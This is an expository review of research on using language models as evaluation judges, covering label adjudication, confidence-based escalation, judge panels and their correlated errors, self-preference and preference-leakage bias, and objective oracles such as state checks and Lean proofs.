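*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges, GPT-6 Astra and JEV. JEV is a fast commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict but no text. The team adjudicated 183 of 990 benchmark items, taking all 108 on which exactly one judge matched the existing label, all 55 on which neither did, and 20 of the 827 on which both did. A team member ruled on each item without seeing the label or the verdicts, and the team shuffled the order of paired answers.

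On JudgeBench, the judges had to pick the correct answer from two. They disagreed on 69 items, and the rulings favoured GPT-6 on 57 of these and JEV on one. The other 11 had no clear winner. This was good evidence that GPT-6's higher score reflected better judgment rather than errors in the labels.

The labels on HaluEval, a test of whether an answer is supported by given evidence, were much worse. Both judges had contradicted the label on 26 items, and the rulings favoured the judges on 24 of them. JEV was slightly ahead on the original labels, at 87.5% to 86.7%, but GPT-6 led by 98.3% to 95.8% on the corrected ones.

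The check of agreed items is the weak point. The rulings confirmed 18 of the 20 labels and left two undecided. Finding no clear error in 20 items is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, yet the corrected scores assume that every unchecked label is right. The team had also planned a second human pass but used Claude Fable 5.1 instead, and an author settled the 39 items on which the person and the model differed. Even after careful adjudication, 36 of the 183 final rulings, about a fifth, were indecisive.

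Blinding the human labelers also matters. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported claims in summaries. On one benchmark, at least one model disagreed with the label on 41 of 235 summaries. Two of the authors ruled on all 41, and they could see the original label and the models' reasons. If the two authors still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by a vote that included the two models' verdicts.

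With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy rose by 8.5 points and GPT's by 4.3. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, as many of HaluEval's were, but this procedure cannot establish whether the models were right or only persuasive. It also still counts both models as correct on every item where they made the same mistake as the label.

### Choosing items in other ways

If there is only one judge and no existing label, evaluators could send experts the items on which the judge is least certain. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for that uncertainty. The judge may be unable to predict what people would say, in which case a few labels help, or people may themselves disagree about the item, in which case more labels will not resolve the disagreement.

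Lail tested this with dice whose true bias was known. A judge, GPT-5.6-terra, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Its stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the description said only that the die was weighted, although its predictions were about equally inaccurate in both cases. Choosing items by low stated confidence did no better than choosing at random.

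Lail then used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and sent a tenth of them for more labels. Choosing that tenth with a statistical model that separated ignorance from disagreement removed 83% more error than choosing it by total uncertainty. But the much simpler rule of picking the items with the fewest labels so far did about as well.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) chooses a whole sample instead of individual items. It draws 20 random samples and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full data. People label only that sample. Across 15 data sets, estimates of how well the judge's scores tracked people's had 18.7% less error than with random selection.

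The method does not guarantee that estimates are right on average, and it relies on agreement between models to predict agreement with people. This is a sensible tradeoff when a team is choosing between judge prompts. For a high-impact claim, random sampling within known groups is easier to defend because an outsider can calculate the margin of error without trusting any model.

### Escalation with a guarantee

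Escalation uses human labels to decide which of a judge's verdicts to accept. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025), a cheap judge compares two answers and estimates its confidence. If the confidence is above a threshold set using human labels, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the comparison goes to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict and a person can decide.

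The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people on the accepted verdicts, and a permitted chance of missing it, such as 10%. The procedure chooses the thresholds for accepting verdicts using a labelled calibration set. It starts with a very strict threshold and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement from the items that pass. If this limit is below the 10% disagreement the target allows, it tries a slightly looser threshold. If people disagree with 12 of 200 accepted verdicts, the upper limit is about 9% and the search continues. With 15 disagreements, the limit is just over 10% and the search stops at the previous threshold.

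Jung and colleagues estimate confidence by running the judge once for each of up to five people, each time showing it a few of that person's example preferences. If the judge's predictions differ between runs, confidence is low. For GPT-4, this halved the gap between estimated confidence and actual agreement.

One study tested a chain of three judges, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on pairs of summaries with a 90% target. The accepted verdicts met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The chain accepted 55.7% of the pairs, so people would still have had to judge the other 44%. GPT-4 never met the target when it had to judge every pair.

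Later results are less encouraging. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested the method with newer open models, 500 calibration items and a target of 85% agreement. The method was guaranteed to meet that target in at least 90% of runs. The table shows how often it did so with the original confidence measure and two chains of judges, both ending in GPT-OSS-120B.

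| Data set | Llama3-8B, then Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-7B, then Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 37.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 74.0% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 59.0% |

Only two of the eight settings reached 90%. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence scores that do not rise steadily with human agreement. Some failures may also be due to chance, since each run measured agreement on a limited test sample. Their own confidence measure improved every figure, but it also reached 90% in only two settings.

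*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the task to choosing the best of ten answers. Versions of the original method met their target in 48% to 79% of runs, again short of the promised 90%. Narrowing the ten answers to a shortlist first raised this to between 90% and 97%. The original guarantee covered only pairs, so this result tests an extension of the method. The two later papers share authors and each proposes a replacement for the original method, so an independent test would be valuable.

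Escalation can still save money without a formal guarantee. Li, Miao and colleagues fixed a threshold in advance and sent JEV's less confident verdicts to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, this combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets, it matched GPT-6 but escalated 74% of the pairs. The approach fails when a judge is wrong but confident. On 200 general answers judged without reference text, JEV and two GPT models agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, yet their average confidence was above 90%.

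Even a guarantee that holds covers only average agreement on the accepted items, so a safety claim needs a separate limit on false passes.

### How many labels a judge can save

All of these methods need human labels, and there is a mathematical limit to how many a judge can replace. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the candidate system, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

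An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a candidate is right on 98% of questions and 98% of the judge's verdicts are right. The most useful judge with that accuracy would fail all the wrong answers, which are 2% of the total, and another 2% that are correct. Half of the answers it failed would be correct, and only people could tell which ones.

If the judge can score an unlimited number of answers, prediction-powered inference reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The table gives the result for three cases.

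| Candidate's answers that are right | Judge's verdicts that are right | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98%, with errors arranged as above | 49% |
| 20% | 82%, the judge in the earlier example | 35% |
| 80% | 98%, equally accurate on correct and wrong answers | 88% |

A judge that is far more accurate than the candidate can therefore eliminate the need for most of the human labels, but the second row shows that a more accurate judge does not always do this.

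The limit matters most when a developer tests its newest model, because there may be no better model to act as judge. But the limit depends on how accurate the judge's verdicts are compared with the candidate's answers, and judging can be easier than answering. In Microsoft's medical evaluation, the judge, o3, could see the published diagnosis, and physicians agreed with 96% of the verdicts they checked. The diagnostic tool was right at most 85.5% of the time, so the limit probably did not apply.

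It is more likely to apply when no reference exists, as with open-ended advice or a new piece of research. A judge that agrees with people only 56% of the time on evenly balanced labels, as the best of the three judges did on the 200 general answers, would save the experts almost no time. Saving even half of their time may be worthwhile, but the developer must pay for the other half again with each new system. Reusing old labels avoids that cost only if the judge makes the same errors on the new system's answers, and in Fiedler's biology test the judge's errors were not the same.

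## The case for panels, and whether judges err independently

Evaluators who favour panels try to reduce a judge's errors instead of measuring and correcting them. They ask several different models to judge the same answer, then combine the verdicts, usually by majority vote, hoping that when one judge is wrong the others will outvote it.

The argument for panels goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors err independently, adding jurors makes the majority more accurate, until it is almost certain to be right. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A majority of nine such judges is right 98% of the time.

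The possible gain is even larger for false passes. If each of three judges passes 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three pass the same wrong answer 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure is 20%, so the reliability of a unanimous pass depends on how much the judges' errors overlap.

### The panel that beat GPT-4

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Pat Verga's team at the AI company Cohere made the practical case for panels. Their panel combined three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. It cost less than a seventh as much to run as GPT-4. In one test, the judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of questions.

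| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but its lead over its own best member was never more than 0.014, and Haiku alone did better on HotpotQA. GPT-4's poor result was partly due to its prompt. When the team told it not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The results are better evidence that small models can compare an answer with a reference than that voting adds much accuracy.

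The panel did make the results steadier. On a harder set of questions, the gap between the judge's score and the human score varied less across candidate systems, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. The best judge also differed between question sets, so the panel would have been a fairly safe choice for an evaluator without labels to identify the best one.

### Three forms of shared-model bias

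The simplest form of shared-model bias is self-preference, in which a judge favours answers that it or a related model wrote. Verga's team found that, on one set of questions, each model's score was most inflated when it judged itself. GPT-4 also ranked another version of GPT-4 second among a group of chatbots, while people ranked that version fourth.

Choosing a judge from a different company, as evaluators often do in response, may not be enough. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without reference answers. They also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and the similarity of its answers to each judge's. Their measure of similarity works like kappa, except that the expected agreement is what two unrelated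 models with the same accuracies would reach. Two models therefore don't count as similar merely because both are usually right.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the team controlled for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model was right 41% of the time in the multiple-choice test and the Llama model 51%.

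Shared-model bias can also arise without any preference for a related model's style, when a judge accepts a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models make the same mistake, using the recorded answers of more than 350 models. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

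Kim and colleagues then used a judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and too little to models more accurate than itself. An example shows why. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and marks two candidate systems:

| | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 60% | 90% |
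| Judge and candidate both right | 55% | 76% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 6% |
| Both wrong with the same answer (60% of the row above) | 9% | 3.6% |
| Score the judge gives | 64% | 79.6% |

The judge accepts every answer that matches its own, so a candidate's score is the sum of the second and fourth rows. The stronger candidate's true lead of 30 points shrinks to about 16. A judge that reads an answer's reasoning may do better, because a good argument can show the judge that its own answer is wrong. But the example shows why the problem is worst when a developer tests a model stronger than any available judge.

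The third form is harder to detect because it comes from the candidate's training. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one. If the judge is that "teacher" or a related model, the new model may have learned habits the judge likes. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this by training copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, on 30,000 answers from different teachers, then having the teachers judge the students against each other.

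Suppose the student trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of its comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. The team calculated this percentage for each student with its own teacher as judge, then averaged the results to get the preference leakage score. The table shows how the score changed as the judge became less closely related to the teacher.

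| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, however, the score was close to zero. This may mean that neither judge favoured its own student. But the score depends on a difference between the two judges, so it would also be near zero if both preferred the same student.

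The judges seemed unaware of the connection, since they did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers. The answers did carry recognisable traces of the teacher, because a small text classifier picked the right teacher out of three 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style roughly halved the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

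A buyer usually can't rule out this bias, because few developers publish their training data. Even a small share of the teacher's answers in the training mix had some effect. The most effective remedy the team tried was adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of human labels, which reduced its measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points. A panel whose members had different teachers could also help, but only if their errors differed.

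### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel contains. The nine judges, drawn from seven model families, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of Llama 4, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets. One hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct.

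Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every pair of judges' errors. A correlation of 1 means that two judges fail on exactly the same items, and 0 means that one judge's errors give no information about the other's. On the first dataset, MNLI, the average over the 36 pairs was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes. Pollsters use it because ten people from one household usually provide less information about a country than ten strangers. For k judges, it is

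effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

For this panel, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. The average of the nine judges' errors is about as steady as the average of two independent judges' errors. If the correlation stays the same, adding more judges raises the total toward a limit of 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges provide about 1.95 effective votes, so the last four add little.

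Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. The simulation kept each judge's usual mistakes and allowed for some items being harder than others, but drew the nine verdicts separately. The table compares the results on the three inference datasets and on RewardBench, where the judges picked the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
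|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel was 22 points less accurate than it would have been if its judges had erred independently. On the other three datasets, its best member did better alone. But an evaluator needs labels to know which member is best, and on MNLI the panel beat the average judge's 67.5% accuracy. This fits the 2024 results, in which the panel was a safe choice but barely better than its best member.

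All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, but if their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never be wrong. Experts who review only the items on which judges disagree would miss all the errors in unanimous verdicts.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. When Kohli gave more weight to the more accurate judges, accuracy on MNLI rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid-Skene, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes without correct labels, lowered it to 70.7%. Across all four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with similar errors, closed 21%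 of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

### How far these results apply

The labels treated as correct are the weakest part of the inference tests. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so a judge could be marked wrong for a reading that 40 of 100 people chose. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings, but this cannot explain the whole result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The figure was lowest on RewardBench, whose labels do not come from a vote among 100 people.

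Kohli estimated that human panels would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison somewhat favours people. Kohli drew human labels at random for each item, so the analysis could not detect two people who repeatedly make the same mistakes. The labellers' votes also determined which answer counted as correct.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are also old models, from 2024, and the best judges now make far fewer errors on questions with definite answers. But the errors that remain may not be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of 5.5 percentage points in agreement on errors, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer. Goel and colleagues found the same trend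 among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

These two studies used multiple-choice questions, and all of Kohli's tasks had two or three possible verdicts. Errors might overlap less when judges assess a long report, because there are more ways to be wrong, but they might overlap more if every judge overrates the same confident style.

### What each kind of diversity buys

Running the same model several times adds the least evidence. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from small Qwen3 judges on one benchmark, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. By Kohli's formula, five votes from a Qwen3 judge are worth barely more than one independent vote, and five from a MiniMax judge are worth 1.3 to 1.4.

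Panels of models from different families do better than repeated runs of one model, but most of the gain comes from using different models, even if they share a family. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. Nine judges would have about 2.0 effective votes at a correlation of 0.44 and 2.2 at 0.39. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Mixing families is still worthwhile because it protects against self-preference by stopping the candidate's own model from deciding the result alone.

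Different training data should help more, judging by how far the leakage score fell when the teacher and judge were less closely related. But it is hard to know whether two models' training data differ. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. An evaluator who chose them because they came from different companies would have had almost no protection against shared errors.

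Judges can also differ in method. JEV is fast and returns a probability without written reasoning, so it might be expected to fail on different answers from a model that reasons first. To test this, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared JEV and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, each with three current language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges applied rubrics to essays, dialogue and other texts that people had already rated.

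The team checked whether the language models repeated JEV's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria. The models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors. No panel that Rao and Callison-Burch tried was significantly more accurate than its best member.

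Some of these shared errors may be differences of convention between models and people. Human raters disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 JEV errors that had several ratings. Most of the judges also gave lower grades than people did, perhaps because the raters followed rules that the judges never saw. Giving the judges those rules might remove a shared error that adding another judge would not. An OpenAI model also labelled some of the Decider's training data, so the Decider was not fully independent of GPT-5.6 Luna despite its different method.

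Giving judges evidence has produced the clearest improvement so far. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true factual claims and made false versions by changing a number or a name. Three small models from different families judged the claims from memory, then with a trusted reference text. To exclude very obscure facts, Zhou and Lin measured unanimous errors only on false claims that GPT-4o had recognised as false.

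| Altered detail | All three accept, from memory | Compared with independent errors | All three accept, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 15.9% | 3.1 times as often | 0% |
| Name | 3.1% | 18.1 times as often | 0% |

These false claims contradicted their references directly, which made them easy to catch. A harder test used 190 scientific claims that published research contradicted. The panel unanimously accepted ten from memory and none when it could read the abstract of the relevant paper. A second panel, made up of much larger models, unanimously accepted 21 from memory, so using larger models did not remove the shared errors.

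References help only with errors they can expose. When a simple keyword search supplied the evidence for the scientific claims, the panel accepted about 2% of false claims instead of 21%, but the share of true claims it accepted also fell, from about 60% to 30%. References made the panel worse on claims that contradicted themselves, where it accepted 14% of the false ones instead of about 1%. The judges may have checked each claim against the reference and paid less attention to whether the claim made sense. Running code or searching a database might help a judge as a reference does, but Zhou and Lin tested only written evidence.

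### Better uses of a panel's votes

A majority vote ignores much of the information in a panel's votes, and two replies to the pessimistic results use those votes in other ways. In the first, evaluators use human labels to turn the votes into a probability that an answer is correct. A judge that is wrong 70% of the time is useless in a majority vote, but if evaluators know to reverse its verdicts, it is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. A weak judge's disagreement can also indicate that an item is difficult.

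Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared full panels with panels of only the most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, the full panel consisted of 174 reward models, which are trained to score answers. Li fitted the probabilities on half of the labelled items and tested them on the other half. The full panel had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. Log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better. The full panel also did better than the top five on the three other benchmarks.

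The difference is small in absolute terms. A panel that always gave the right answer a probability of 99.4% would have a log loss of about 0.006, and one that always gave it 98.7% would have a log loss of about 0.013. Before this calibration, dropping weak judges could make the panel's verdicts more accurate. The result is compatible with Kohli's because a weak judge can improve a probability without improving the majority verdict. Li's mathematical argument for keeping every judge also assumes that judges err independently, and Li found the least benefit where judges duplicated one another. The method still needs labels, so it extends the approach of correcting a judge with human labels.

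The second reply is to let a minority of the judges reject an answer, which suits judges that pass too many bad answers. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

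The team tested each method on six candidate systems by comparing its estimate of the share of valid feedback with the human figure. The worst error was 17.6 points for a single judge and 14.8 for a majority vote. It fell to 2.8 under a veto rule that let any four of the 14 judges reject an item. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project's page at the National University of Singapore, presents the drop from 14.8 to 2.8 as the gain from the veto.

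Much of that gain came from cleaning the data. When the majority vote had an error of 14.8 points, nearly 10% of the judges' outputs were missing or unusable. After the team repaired most of them, the majority vote's worst error was 4.8 points, and the veto reduced that to 2.8. But the veto worked almost as well without the repairs. The team used human labels to choose four as the threshold, and a different task might need a different number.

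The veto's estimate is also better than its individual verdicts. It passed 95.5% of valid feedback and caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, a judge with those rates passes

0.925 × 95.5% + 0.075 × 69.1% = 93.5%

This is within a percentage point of the truth only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. For a system whose feedback is valid only 60% of the time, the same error rates would give a score of 85%. The veto therefore worked well for estimating the average quality of good systems, but it would be a poor safeguard against individual bad answers. When Jain and colleagues estimated each judge's error rates from labelled feedback and corrected for them, the largest error fell to 1.2 percentage points.

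A stricter veto would catch more wrong answers but reject more correct ones. If three independent judges each reject 10% of correct answers and any one of them can veto, the panel rejects 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of correct answers. This may be acceptable if a person reviews every rejected answer, as a hospital might require, but that review would be expensive for a developer with a million answers to score.

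### What would settle the matter

The most useful new test would give current models a high-impact task with known answers, such as finding diagnostic errors that doctors have since confirmed. Evaluators would use one set of labeled cases to choose the best single judge and another to compare it with the panel, so that neither is chosen for its results on the test cases. To learn which kind of diversity helps, they would need to vary one kind at a time. This is easy for access to evidence, because the same judges can work with and without it. It is much harder for training data, because researchers would have to train equally capable models on different data.

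A developer can measure how often all the judges on a particular panel pass the same wrong answer. If three judges each pass 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three will pass 0.8% of them. To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, the developer would need about 373 wrong answers with no unanimous pass among them. If one answer in ten is wrong, finding that many means labelling about 3,730 answers. A developer using a panel therefore still needs human labels when the claim depends on a very low rate of false passes.

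Showing that the errors are not independent takes much less work. If they were independent, every judge would pass about one of 100 wrong answers, and the chance of all the judges passing the same five or more would be below 0.2%. A developer that finds five can stop treating the judges' agreement as independent confirmation.

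## The case for objective oracles, and where oracles err

Evaluators who prefer objective oracles want the verdict on a high-impact claim to come from a fixed procedure or an observed fact, because a panel of model judges may share the same errors. A proof checker or a thermometer shares no training data with the candidate system. A confident, well-written wrong answer may persuade a model judge, but it doesn't change the result of a program that compares the final number with the correct one. Anyone with the same files can also rerun that program and should get the same verdict.

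### Where a verdict gets its authority

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a language model helps to decide whether software works correctly. Software testers call whatever makes that decision an oracle, even if it is a model, so not all of these oracles are objective. Mughal and Bilal separate three questions about an oracle:

- its source of authority, meaning what someone would point to when defending the verdict
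- its form, such as an expected value or a condition that the output must meet
- its mechanism, meaning how it arrives at a pass or fail, for example by running code or by asking a model.

Their example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the function should return "false" for 1900. The table shows how each of the seven sources of authority could support that verdict.

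| Source of authority | Support for the verdict on 1900 |
|---|---|
| Written specification | The rule for century years |
| Separate implementation | Another calendar program gives the same answer |
| Earlier version | The last release gave the same answer |
| Current code and its tests | The function already behaves this way |
| A person's criteria | A reviewer decided what to accept |
| A model's own knowledge | A language model recalls that 1900 was not a leap year |
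| Absence of obvious failure | The function did not crash |

In this scheme, "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is produced, not the source it relies on. Microsoft's medical judge compared each diagnosis with a published one, so its verdicts relied on the published diagnosis, although the model could still misread it. A judge that graded the same diagnoses from memory would produce scores that looked the same but relied only on its training.

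Some checks only look objective. A line of test code that compares an output with an expected value works the same way every time, but if a model supplied that value from memory, the test only compares the output with the model's opinion. Some systems have one model write several versions of a program and treat the output they agree on as correct, which has the same weakness as a panel of similar judges. Just over half of the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed reached verdicts without any specification.

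Their framework ranks sources by how well someone could defend a verdict, not by measured error rates. They point out that a faulty specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program.

### Five kinds of objective oracle

This table ranks five oracles from least to most likely to be wrong about what they check. The ranking is based on how the oracles work, because nobody has measured all five on the same claims.

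| Oracle | What it checks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of a proof follows the rules of logic | The formal statement may differ from the claim |
| Exact answer | The final answer equals the known one | The answer key may be wrong, or a guess may be right |
| State inspection | Files, settings and records are as they should be after a task | The list of conditions may be incomplete |
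| Test suite | A program gives the expected results on chosen inputs | The tests may miss errors or demand unstated details |
| Measured outcome | What happened to patients, users or machines | Chance or some other cause may explain the result |

Ranking the checks by how closely they measure what people want to know almost reverses the order. A hospital wants to know whether fewer patients come to harm, and only measuring outcomes answers that directly. But outcomes are slow and expensive to measure. Suppose doctors miss 10% of serious illnesses and a diagnostic tool would reduce this to 8%. A trial would need about 3,200 patients with the tool and 3,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

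### Oracles and model judges on the same tasks

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared state inspection with a model judge. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including browsers and office software. When an AI agent finishes a task, a program runs about seven checks on the saved files, databases and settings. People also judged 120 completed tasks. The program agreed with them on 113 (94%) and the model judge on 95 (79%).

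The judge worked from the agent's own record and screenshots, where an important mistake can look tiny. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, the error is hard to see in a screenshot but obvious in the file. So part of the program's lead came from better evidence, and a judge that could open the files might narrow the gap. The gap was smaller on individual checks, at 97.3% to 92.2%, but an agent completes a task only if it passes every check, so one wrong verdict can change the result.

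AI agents wrote the checking programs, which needed a lot of debugging and at first agreed with people only 85.2% of the time. To find the faults, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each program's verdict with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong in 76 of these. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of the 76 and raised agreement with people to 94.1%, so more than half of the final lead over the judge came from debugging. The team also left out 17 tasks that a program could not fully check, for example because someone had to see whether an arrow in a diagram connected the right boxes, so the comparison covers only tasks that suit an oracle.

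In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) studied programs that language models write to simulate a process, such as handling loan applications, and predict what would happen if something changed. Developers usually check that such a program reproduces past records, but this can miss serious faults. In one loan process, every applicant had taken exactly one day to complete a form. A model-written program used one day for every applicant and matched the records perfectly. When the researchers tested it with an applicant who finished in one second, the time it predicted was a full day too late.

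The team's tool, Vouch, looks for such faults without knowing the right answer. It changes an input of the kind the question is about and checks whether the program responds as the written rules require. For instance, it can make another applicant take an hour longer, then check that this applicant's results change and nothing earlier does. On 2,028 answers, the team compared Vouch with a judge based on Claude Haiku, with both accepting the same number. Vouch accepted 3 wrong answers (0.2% of those it accepted), and the judge accepted about 20 (1.1%).

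With its own, slightly stricter cut-off, the judge accepted somewhat fewer answers, and its error rate among them fell to 0.6%. Neither Vouch nor a judge based on the stronger Claude Sonnet accepted any wrong answers in a sample of 101, but the sample contained at most four. The result is therefore good evidence against using a small model as the judge, but it doesn't show whether Vouch is better than a strong one.

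Vouch also declined 7.1% of the correct answers. When the team changed the rules by adding one worker to a process, nearly half of the programs' answers were wrong, and Vouch accepted none, right or wrong, because the programs no longer matched the records. A simpler check, which accepted an answer only if Claude Haiku reached the same one by reading the documents, gave usable answers to 47% of the questions with no errors. In this case, a model's reading was more useful than the oracle.

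### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

The clearest case for an oracle is in mathematics. In the language Lean, people or AI systems can write a statement and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the aim of such formal proofs is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture".

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.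 But with the Lean version, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, or a second model's opinion of it, to accept that the theorem is true.

A proof checker can also catch errors that human reviewers miss. When the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into formal proofs, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine.

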